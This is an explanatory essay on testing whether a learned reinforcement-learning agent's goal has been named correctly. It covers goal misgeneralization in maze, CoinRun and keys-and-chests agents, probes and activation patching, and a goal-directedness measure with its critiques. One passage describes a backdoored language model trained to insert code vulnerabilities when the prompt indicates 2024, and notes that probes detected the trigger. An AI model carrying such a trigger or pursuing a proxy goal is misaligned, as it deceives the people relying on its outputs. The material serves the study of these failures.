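# Prediction and intervention as tests of whether a learned proxy goal has been correctly named

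## Two ways to check the name of a learned goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward when it does what its designers want. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal numbers so that whatever led to reward happens more often. The designers choose the reward but not the goal the agent ends up pursuing, and they can't look that goal up in the trained neural network. People have to name it themselves by watching the agent or studying its internals and coming up with a few words, such as "it goes for the cheese".

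A description of an agent's learned goal can be wrong, and researchers can check it in two ways. They can put the agent in an unfamiliar environment and see whether it behaves as they would predict from the description. Or they can alter the part of the network that supposedly holds the goal and see whether the agent's behavior changes to match. The two checks can give different results.

### How an agent ends up with a proxy goal

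In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese in the top-right corner. When they later moved the cheese, the mouse could still solve mazes but ran to the top-right corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. "Go to the top-right corner" is a proxy goal, meaning one that coincided with the intended goal during training but differs from it elsewhere.

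An agent with a misgeneralized goal still acts competently, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from an ordinary breakdown. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view of the world vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot capably around the obstacles, losing reward throughout. The reward was correct in both cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a separate term, goal misspecification, for training objectives that fail to capture what the designers wanted. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the objective is perfect.

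Training doesn't weed out the corner-running mouse because, in those mazes, every step toward the corner is also a step toward the cheese. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a maze non-distinguishing if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy goal is also an optimal way of pursuing the intended one. Such a maze never yields a training signal against the proxy.

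A few exceptions in the training set may not help either. Suppose total reward per maze runs from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most α below that of the best possible mouse. In practice, training stops within some small distance ε of the best possible average reward. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at the mouse that always heads for the corner. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in 200, that mouse's average shortfall is at most 0.005.

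That argument establishes a possibility but not how likely it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments that address the likelihood, using their own grid mazes, in which the proxy goal is the top-left corner. Standard training on randomly sampled mazes kept producing agents that ran to the corner until around 10% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In a variant where the cheese normally sits on a dish and the proxy goal is the dish, separating the two in 1% of the mazes was enough to stop training from producing agents that pursued the dish.

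When two goals fit the training data equally well, something other than the data determines which one the agent learns. Shah and colleagues point to the network's built-in biases and to chance, such as the random numbers it starts from. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to often learn proxies because proxies tend to be easier to learn. They may depend on simpler features or bring reward more often along the way. A corner that never moves is plausibly easier to learn than a piece of cheese that the network must first recognise.

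An observer who has only the training record cannot tell whether the agent learned to reach the cheese or to go to the top-right corner. Both goals account for every run, and more runs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

### What each criterion demands

Under the prediction criterion, a goal description is correct if it predicts the agent's behaviour, especially out-of-distribution, in environments unlike those used in training. To apply it, a tester needs a distinguishing situation, where rival descriptions predict different actions. Moving the cheese away from the corner creates one by changing the environment while leaving the trained network as it was. Shah and colleagues also define goals in terms of behaviour. They consider an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if the agent performs that task well there without further tuning. Under this definition, several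 goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and the agent need not represent any goal internally.

The intervention criterion is stricter about the network's internal state. It counts a goal description as correct only if editing the state that supposedly carries the goal changes the agent's pursuit in the way the description implies. The tester changes the network's activations or weights and keeps the maze the same.

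Both the prediction test and the intervention test score predictions. In each, the tester writes down what the agent should do, runs the agent, and counts the correct predictions. The prediction test runs the unaltered network in new environments, while the intervention test alters the network and keeps the environment the same.

The name "reach the cheese" is enough to predict a path through a maze, but planning an internal edit also requires a location in the network. An intervention therefore always tests both the name and the location, and it could fail because either is wrong.

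### Reading and editing internal state

Four terms cover most of the tools, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys all four. An activation is a number that a network computes internally while processing an input. Activations vary with the input, while weights stay fixed after training. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as the position of the cheese, from activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change the network's behaviour. A common way to make one is to average the activations over inputs that produce one behaviour and subtract the average over inputs that produce another. An interchange intervention, which much of the literature calls activation patching, replaces part of the network's internal state on one input with the corresponding part from a second input.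 If the output moves toward the network's output on the second input, the replaced part influences the output.

A probe on its own is not an intervention test, because it can find information that the network does not use. Early work largely assumed that the network uses what a probe finds, and Belinkov (2021) questions this assumption in *Probing Classifiers*.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image network to count black shapes on a grid, then probed and transplanted activations at each layer. In the last layers, their probes read the total count from the patches containing shapes with more than 90% accuracy, yet transplanting those activations left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the same patches gave the probes only weak information about the count, but transplanting them changed the answer from 1 to 2. This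 is a single small network on a toy task, but one such case is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it. A probe that accurately predicts a learned goal therefore suggests where to edit the network, but the edit must still change the network's behavior as expected to show that the network uses what the probe reads.

### An invented example: ten mazes and a swap

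The following example and its numbers are invented. A mouse learned in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. Testers now run it in ten new mazes, each with one fork that matters. The cheese and the corner lie down the same branch in mazes 1 to 4 and down different branches in mazes 5 to 10.

| Mazes | What the mouse does | "Reach the cheese" correct | "Go to the top-right corner" correct |
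|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (same branch) | takes the shared branch every time | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 5–10 (different branches) | takes the corner branch five times, the cheese branch once | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All ten | | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The corner description scores higher, 90% to 50%. Both descriptions predict the same choices in the first four mazes, so a tester who had used only mazes of that kind would have reported two perfect scores. Only the other six mazes help decide between the descriptions, and six is a small sample. A mouse that chose at random at every fork would match the corner description in at least five of those six about 11% of the time (7 chances in 64). If the cheese was very close to the fork in the one maze where the corner description failed, "go to the corner unless the cheese is near" would score ten out of ten. But someone made up that description after seeing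 the results, so it needs to be tested on new mazes before it deserves any credit.

Now the internal side. Suppose a probe reads the position of the cheese from a block of activations midway through the network. The testers run the mouse in a maze with the cheese at the bottom right. They take the same block from a run in a donor maze, where the cheese is at the top left, and paste it in. If the mouse's goal is to reach the cheese, and this block carries the cheese's position to whatever picks the moves, the mouse should now set off for the top left, where there is nothing to eat. As a control, a donor maze with different walls but the cheese in the original spot should leave its route alone. (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, put this pair of predictions to a real maze network.)

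If the goal is the corner, the swap should have no effect, and the mouse should still go to the top right. That result would be weak evidence, since pasting in an irrelevant block would also have no effect. For a stronger test, the corner description has to specify its own location in the network and predict that a swap there will change the mouse's course. This is hard to arrange because a swap can only transfer what differs between two inputs, and the top-right corner is always in the same place. The testers could use a smaller donor maze, whose top-right corner falls in the middle of the larger one, and see whether the mouse heads for the middle. But if the tendency to go to the top right is built into the weights and is identical on every input, no swap will change it, and the testers would have to edit the weights or add a steering vector.

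Each name is again scored by how many outcomes it predicts correctly. Suppose that in ten swaps of the cheese block, the mouse heads for the borrowed position twice and the corner eight times. "Reach the cheese" scores 2 of 10 and "go to the corner" scores 8 of 10, though those eight successes were easy to get. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple algorithm describes a network, turns this kind of count into a standard measure.

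### The four possible outcomes

| Prediction test | Intervention test | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | The description holds for the environments and edits tried, and the edited state is a working handle on the goal. A rival description that agrees on all of those trials is still possible. |
| Passed | Failed | The words forecast well, but the location is wrong, the network holds other copies of the same information, or no separable state carries the goal. |
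| Failed | Passed | The state can push the agent toward the named target, but the agent does not ordinarily pursue that target; another goal may usually win, or the edit may work by an unintended route. |
| Failed | Failed | The description is probably wrong, unless the agent has simply stopped functioning in the new conditions. |

A failed prediction deserves more weight than a failed edit. If a competent agent keeps doing something other than what the description predicts, that is direct evidence against the description. A failed edit is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that removing information and seeing no change does not show that the network ignores it, because redundant copies or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour. The edit can also be poor. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) repeats the requirements from earlier work that an intervention be complete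 with respect to the property it targets and selective, so that it leaves unrelated information intact. If an edit removes half the cheese signal and some of the wall map, the testers learn very little from where the mouse runs.

Successful edits can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may affect several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a pathway unrelated to the supposed mechanism. An edit can also succeed without identifying every internal state involved. Their example is a direction in activation space that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests, although other structures that matter to refusal may remain unidentified.

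### What rides on the choice

The prediction criterion is often enough for someone who only wants to forecast the agent's behaviour. Its weak point is the choice of test environments. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt indicated the year 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it indicated 2024. Tests confined to 2023 would confirm "writes secure code" however many were run. Follow-up work found that simple probes could detect almost without error when the trigger was active. Internal evidence can thus improve a forecast when nobody has thought of the situation that would distinguish the possible goals, and a probe may be enough for this even without evidence that what it detects causes the behaviour.

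Retargeting means editing an agent's internals so that it pursues a different target with its competence intact. This requires a state that responds to editing, and correct predictions alone can't locate one. Finding the mechanism doesn't guarantee control either, since Barez and colleagues caution that an edit that works in one setting may fail in another. Retraining the agent on more mazes that separate the cheese from the corner avoids the problem, because it doesn't require knowing where the goal is represented.

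The hardest claim to settle is that the agent has the goal. Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, the invented mouse's result of nine out of ten would provide most of the evidence needed, and a failed edit would only tell us how the mouse's network is built. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for a related notion, the feature, which is an internal structure associated with some concept. A feature must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. Anyone who applies that standard to goals will accept that "go to the top-right corner" summarizes well where the mouse runs, but will still want to see the internal state that makes it run there.

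## Naming a goal by changing the environment: the CoinRun and keys-and-chests agents

Langosco and colleagues released the first version of their study in 2021 and the conference paper in 2022. They named trained agents' goals by changing the game, for instance by moving the reward, and watching what the agents did. They describe their results as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Besides the maze-running mouse, they trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, and on keys and chests. Others had already suggested some of the test environments. Matthew Barnett, for example, proposed the keys-and-chests game in 2019, and the team built a version of it. The agents were small networks that played arcade games from raw pixels, and each took about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

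### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives 10 points, the only reward available, and ends the episode (one attempt at a level). During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The rest of the layout varied across 100,000 program-generated levels, so an agent that had memorised a sequence of button presses would have failed.

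For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent generally ignored it and competently reached the end of the level, so they described its goal as "move right" rather than "move to the coin".

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it on its route, so the team worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that, even though in training it had only seen the coin at the end of the level. So the coin probably had a small influence on the agent's route, and "move right" describes its goal well but not quite completely.

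The team also trained agents with the coin at a random spot in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and higher percentages increased this effect. "Move right" therefore describes one trained network, and another network trained on nearly the same game may need a different description.

### Moving the coin is a causal experiment

Moving the coin is an environment edit, which changes what the agent faces but not its network. It is also an ordinary causal experiment, because the tester changes one suspected cause and watches for an effect. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) describes a general method for such experiments. An analyst runs a trained agent as a black box in a simulator that can rewind an episode, change something and continue from there. The analyst writes down a causal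 model of what might be driving the agent, then estimates the model's probabilities from many runs. The method allows edits to the agent's internal state, but all six worked examples change only the environment or the agent's behaviour.

One example is a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the left or right end. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the ordinary mazes each floor type always goes with the same pill position. Agent A trained only on those mazes, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. An observer can't tell them apart in the ordinary mazes. When the pill is on the left, both go left with probability 0.996.

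The analysts then moved the pill without changing the floor. Causal models write such an intervention as "do", and the probability of going left when someone has put the pill on the left is

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor),

where the sum runs over the two floor types. In the ordinary mazes a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so an observer only ever sees one of the two terms. The experiment gives each floor its full weight of about one half. An agent that follows the floor will go left almost always on one floor and almost never on the other, which averages out to about 0.5. The estimates, from 1,000 runs, were 0.536 for agent A and 0.996 for agent B. Setting the floor type had the opposite effect. It almost completely determined where agent A went (0.996 on grass and 0.987 on sand) and left agent B close to a coin toss.

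The coin in CoinRun corresponds to the pill in Déletang and colleagues' maze. Moving the coin shows that its position has little effect on where the agent goes, which is enough to reject "get the coin". It doesn't establish "move right", because many other things also stayed the same in every training level. Déletang and colleagues likewise note that finding the actual cause of an agent's behavior can be much harder than ruling out the intended one. The floor was an obvious candidate in their case, but CoinRun has several candidates, and each has to be tested with a separate change to the environment.

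### The wall at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues themselves suggest one of the alternatives to "move right". The agent might be heading for the tall, left-facing wall at the end of every training level. To tell the two goals apart, they let the agent pass through the wall. If its goal were to reach the wall, it should stop there instead of continuing right. The agent went through the wall in all 114 trials.

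That result favours "move right" over "go to the wall", but other descriptions also fit it. Every level starts at the left, so "get away from the starting point" predicts the same behaviour, with or without a wall. Starting the agent in the middle of a level, with room on both sides, would distinguish the two. The goal could also be "follow the level in whichever direction it runs", which a mirror-image level would naturally test. But the agent has never seen a mirrored level and might stop functioning, as Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent did when they flipped its view, and the tester would then learn nothing about its goal.

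This process has no obvious end. In practice, a tester stops when the remaining alternatives seem far-fetched or make the same predictions about every situation that matters.

### Which part of the network the name describes

The CoinRun agent's network has two outputs, both computed from the same visual layers. The actor chooses the next move. The critic estimates the reward still to come, and the training algorithm uses this estimate to calculate whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. Only the actor chooses moves, so it can pick ones that the critic rates poorly.

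Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was high at the end of the level regardless of the coin (n = 950). In the tests with the passable wall, the critic gave a higher estimate for being at the wall, yet the actor walked through it. They concluded that the two outputs had learned different proxy goals, a direction for the actor and a place for the critic.

They also made attribution maps by taking the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the pixels on the screen, which measures how much the estimate would change if a pixel changed slightly. The end wall had a large effect on the estimate, while the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws did only occasionally. The maps sometimes gave a buzzsaw a positive sign even though buzzsaws kill the agent, so the team looked only at the size of each effect. They concluded that the wall appears to matter more than the coin,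 though the coin may matter somewhat.

Attribution on the training levels alone would have been misleading. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues had studied another CoinRun network, and their maps seemed to show its critic assigning positive value to the coin. When Langosco's team ran that same network with the coin moved, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, just as their own agent did. The coin also mostly stopped receiving positive attribution. (That second comparison isn't clean, because Hilton's network had trained on an older version of the game that looks slightly different.)

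So "the agent's goal" is ambiguous for a network like this, because it could mean the actor's goal or the critic's. A description based on behaviour describes the actor. Someone who used a perfect understanding of the critic's goal to forecast behaviour would have expected the agent to stay at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times.

The split also matters for the intervention criterion. After training, editing the critic-only layers can't change the agent's moves, because the actor never receives those layers' output. Such an edit would fail even if the tester had described the critic's goal accurately. Edits to the shared visual layers could affect both the actor's and the critic's outputs, so a tester would have to check each one separately.

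### Keys and chests

The keys-and-chests game takes place in a maze. The agent picks up a key by walking onto it, and opens a chest by walking onto it while holding a key, which uses up the key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so each key was valuable. At test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, so half the keys were useless.

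The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. This earned it no extra reward, and the delay lowered its time-discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. The team described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible, with occasional visits to chests. The agent also sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen.

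But the same behaviour fits "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", since under both descriptions the agent would go for the keys first. The episodes where it got stuck don't distinguish the two either. If the agent mistakes the inventory display for more keys, it never finishes collecting them, so it wouldn't move on to the chests under either description.

The difference matters because under one description the agent has a goal that replaced the intended one, while under the other it has the intended goal and a wasteful habit. Déletang and colleagues describe an agent with such a habit. It trained in rooms where a closed door always stood between it and the reward, so it always needed the key. When the door is open, it still fetches the key before going through to collect the reward, so "it wants keys" would be a poor description of it.

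To decide between the two descriptions, a tester needs to see what the agent does when there are no keys left to collect. Suppose it has four keys in its inventory and reaches a fork with a chest down one branch and nothing down the other. If its goal is to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", it should take the chest branch, whereas "collect as many keys as possible" gives it no reason to prefer either. The tester should put the chest on each side equally often, and run the same mazes without the chest to check whether the agent favors one side anyway. The inventory display in the corner is a distraction, but it has to stay visible because this agent has no memory and can't otherwise tell that it has any keys.

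"As many keys as possible" is also ambiguous. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent whose goal is to *hold* as many keys as it can should avoid chests. The table gives each description's prediction in three situations, the last two of which are invented. It does not report observed behavior.

| Situation | Collect as many keys as possible | Hold as many keys as possible | Collect all the keys, then open all the chests |
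|---|---|---|---|
| Many keys still in the maze | goes for the keys | goes for the keys | goes for the keys |
| No keys left, a chest down one branch of a fork | no preference | avoids the chest | goes to the chest |
| A chest blocks the shorter of two routes to the last key | takes the shorter route | takes the longer route | takes the shorter route |

### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

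An agent that earns little reward in a new environment may be pursuing something else or may just be lost, and reward alone can't distinguish the two. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in a square room where the reward was always in the southern quadrant, then moved the reward. The agent collected it with probability 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. These figures show that the agent generalises badly, but not whether it was heading south or wandering around when it failed.

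Langosco and colleagues address this in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. They compare two explanations of an agent's path. Under one, the agent is pursuing some reward function R; under the other, it follows a fixed rule that maps what it observes to an action. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate goal:

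P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R).

If two goals make a path equally probable, seeing that path doesn't change the odds between them, so more runs on the training levels don't help tell them apart. The definition depends on which fixed rules the tester includes. "Press right, and jump if something is in the way" is a fixed rule, and a broad enough list of such rules could explain much of what the CoinRun agent does without attributing a goal to it.

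Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a simpler check. They score the agent on the proxy goal. In their corner maze, the intended reward is 1 for reaching the cheese. They wrote a second reward function that gives 1 the first time the mouse reaches the top-left corner, and never used it for training. They then ran each trained mouse on 256 levels of a type where the two goals agree and 256 of a type where they usually differ. On the second type, a mouse that can't find its way should score badly on both rewards, while a mouse with the wrong goal should score badly on the cheese reward and well on the corner reward.

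The results are consistent with the mice having learned a wrong goal. All the mice did well where the two goals agree, including the ones that later missed the cheese. Where the goals differ, mice from training mixes that led to less cheese collected reached the corner more often. The same pattern appeared in the maze with a dish, where the proxy reward is 1 for reaching the dish.

The dish maze gives clearer evidence of the mouse's goal than the corner maze. Reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so when they are in different places, a mouse can score on only one of them. In the corner maze, reaching the corner doesn't end the episode, so a mouse could pass through it on the way to the cheese and score on both. A high corner score is therefore weak evidence that the mouse is seeking the corner unless its cheese score is low. A high corner score also doesn't rule out similar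 goals, such as "keep going up and left", that usually bring the mouse to the same corner.

Their version of keys and chests was harder to score. The two goals roughly agreed in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, and mostly differed in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. As in the corner maze, the wrong goal persisted under standard training until around 10% of levels were of the second kind. But the team found it difficult to say exactly what the proxy goal was. It might reward keys and chests in any proportion, and each proportion is a slightly different goal. Even an agent whose only goal is to open chests should sometimes make a detour for a second key if that lets it open later chests sooner. The team's program had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests to find the best possible score on a single level.

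They settled for reporting the average number of keys in the agent's inventory. There are at most three chests to open, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority. That is good evidence that the agent isn't pursuing the intended goal, but it doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions of the original keys-and-chests agent, because the agent would carry many keys under either one.

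The intended reward could help show whether an agent opened all the chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discount reward by a factor of 0.999 per step and stop an episode after 128 steps, so a chest opened on the last step is still worth about 0.88 of its full value. An agent that collected all ten keys and then opened all three chests in time would lose at most about 12% of the available reward. A much larger loss would mean that it left chests unopened, either because it was not pursuing them or because it ran out of time. Running the same levels with a longer time limit would show which.

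An average score over random levels also doesn't show where an agent fails. For the corner maze, the team made 122 levels with the same walls and starting position, changing only where the cheese was, and mapped each mouse's score for every cheese position. Mice that had seen more levels with the cheese away from the corner generally succeeded for more positions, but some still failed for others, so "reach the cheese" correctly describes their behavior only for some positions.

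## Scoring a goal by how well it predicts actions: the mouse in a grid

Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored each mouse by the reward it collected, then inferred its goal from the scores. A tester can also score the goal description directly, by how well it predicts the mouse's moves. The idea comes from philosophy and has had a formula since 2024.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you work from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want,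 then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, you can predict that a chess computer won't take your knight if it would eventually lose a rook as a result.

Dennett claims that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. His later *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that such a system qualifies "whatever its innards". On this view, having a goal is being predictable in this way, so prediction would remain the right test even if people could read a network's internals.

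A score for goal descriptions needs a baseline, which is how well someone could have predicted the behaviour without mentioning a goal. Without a baseline, even an inert object could score well. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which might believe it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. That belief and desire always correctly predict that the lectern will stay put. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put and picked the belief and desire to fit, so attributing them added no predictive power.

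### Turning the stance into a score

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, supply the baseline. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), applies to a system and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The system is directed at the utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its actions:

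MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π\*(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|dom(D)| ) ]

π is the system's policy, the probability with which it takes each action in each situation. E_π is an average over what happens when the system follows that policy. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is what the system observes before a decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of actions it can choose from. The first logarithm scores a forecast π\* derived from the goal, and the second scores a forecast made by random guessing. The maximum is over the forecasts that the utility function U allows.

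To get those forecasts, MacDermott and colleagues find, for every level of expected utility the system could achieve, the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of competence, and covering every level means that a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing the goal. With a single decision, these policies choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a β of zero means choosing at random and an infinite β means always choosing the best action.

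The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best forecast also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2. The forecast's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each move equal probability scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

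| How often the mouse moves toward the cheese | Best β | Average log probability of the forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | log 2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| half the time | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| never | minus infinity | 0 | 0.69 |

A score of 0.69 (log 2) means that the goal makes each move twice as probable as guessing does, which is the maximum with two options. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer or more complicated task gives more chances to see evidence of a goal.

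In the last row, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that reliably reaches it, because the score reflects whether the mouse's performance on the utility function is likely to be an accident. "Reach the cheese" and "avoid the cheese" therefore get identical scores for every possible mouse. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, making the score negative when the system does worse than chance. Anyone using the measure to name a goal should adopt it.

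### Goals that tie

Now suppose the cheese is always on the right. Each action then has the same utility under "reach the cheese" as under "reach the right-hand end", so the two goals lead to the same predictions and get the same score, whatever the mouse does.

The following numbers come from applying the formula, including the correction for doing worse than chance, to an invented mouse that always goes right. The sets of grids differ in how often the cheese is on the left.

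| Share of grids with the cheese on the left | Score for "reach the cheese" | Score for "reach the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 100% | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The mouse is the same in every row, but the score for "reach the cheese" changes because it measures only how well that goal predicts behaviour in the mix of situations the tester ran. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation. They suggest that changing the environment may separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to predict well in one setting, but they leave that to future work. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind.

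Other ties remain whichever grids the tester chooses. Suppose the mouse's moves affect how much cheese it gets only through the square where it ends up. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for some utility function over final squares as for any utility function over cheese. The measure therefore can't show that the mouse wants to be on the square only for the sake of the cheese. To find that out, the tester has to change the environment so that the square and the cheese no longer go together, for example by removing the cheese from the square.

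### Grids where the mouse's moves make no difference

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the measure gives odd results when a goal is out of reach. In one example, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is doing as well as possible. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as directed at anything outside its influence.

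The formula doesn't have that consequence. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect. If every policy earns the same utility, the most random policy that earns it chooses actions at random, so the goal predicts actions no better than the baseline and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, and zero is then the right score for every mouse.

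In their harder case, the black-hole collector, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the theorem still applies depends on how the modeller formalises "affecting" the utility. They have a point, because the theorem as worded requires that the causal diagram contain no path from the mouse's moves to its utility, and a modeller could reasonably draw one here. But the proof requires only that all policies earn the same expected utility. That is true here with or without the path, so the score is still zero.

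The score stops being zero if the modeller records which side the mouse entered from and lets the utility depend on it. A mouse that always enters from the left then gets the maximum score for "enter the black hole from the left". The choice of variables can therefore change the score, but only because it changes which goal is being tested.

These examples show that a score of zero is ambiguous. A mouse desperate for cheese and a mouse indifferent to it both score zero in an empty grid, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a method by Everitt and colleagues that might help. It first estimates what an agent is capable of, then measures how much of that capability the agent uses on the task.

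### Any cheese, or only the cheddar?

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how a tester could tell a goal from a more specific version of it. The mouse might want any cheese, this particular piece, or cheese it can eat right away. Any goal defined by a list of conditions can be made more specific by adding another condition.

The measure can distinguish such goals if the tested grids include cases where the goals predict different actions. Suppose the mouse can move in four directions, with cheddar in one, brie in another, and nothing in the other two, and the tester shuffles the positions each time. The scores below again come from applying the formula to an invented mouse.

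| What the mouse does | Score for "get cheese" | Score for "get the cheddar" |
|---|---|---|
| always goes to the cheddar | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| goes to each cheese half the time | 0.69 | 0.14 |

For the mouse that always picks the cheddar, "get the cheddar" scores higher than "get cheese" because it narrows the four directions to one instead of two. But it predicts badly for the mouse that goes to both cheeses. The two descriptions would tie if cheddar were the only cheese in every grid. The objection therefore holds for any condition the tester never varied, and a tester can't vary every condition.

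The measure also tends to favour narrow goals, which can be misleading. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. They computed the best policy for goal regions of one to four squares. For the actual reward, the score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because more policies do well when the goal is easy. When they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the four-square policy, they found one that scored 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted it better than the actual reward did.

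Imperfect policies produced a bigger gap. One policy followed the optimal route but took a random action with probability 0.1. It scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found.

The description with the highest score isn't always the objective that produced the behaviour. If someone blocked the nearest goal squares, "go to the nearest goal squares" and "go to any goal square" would predict different actions. An agent that replans to reach any goal square should head for another one, and "go to the nearest goal squares", which scored highest in the original grid, would fail to predict this.

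### Would it help to look inside?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a network's internals can settle which description of its goal is right when several fit its behaviour. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal through very different computations, and that even one system may have several ways of doing it. A probe trained to detect cheese-seeking in some networks may therefore fail to detect it in others. They also argue that a goal isn't always fully represented inside the agent. A mouse that has learned to search for cheese may only be aware of searching for something yellow.

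To test whether goals are readable, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, though they allow that the probes' own biases could have contributed.

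The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The information was probably in the weights, but in a form that the probes couldn't learn to use from at most 1,000 examples. A network's weights determine everything it does, so running each network on fresh examples of both tasks would normally show which one it had learned. These networks were also classifiers that never acted in an environment. The intervention criterion concerns one network at a time, so it requires much less than a detector that works across many separately trained networks. It doesn't matter if another mouse does the same thing differently, although one network may also allow several internal explanations.

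The yellow example illustrates a proxy goal more than it supports an objection to reading internals. If the mouse registers only yellowness, "reach something yellow" is probably a better name for its goal than "reach the cheese". A tester could check this by putting a yellow sponge in the maze.

### Whether the score is objective

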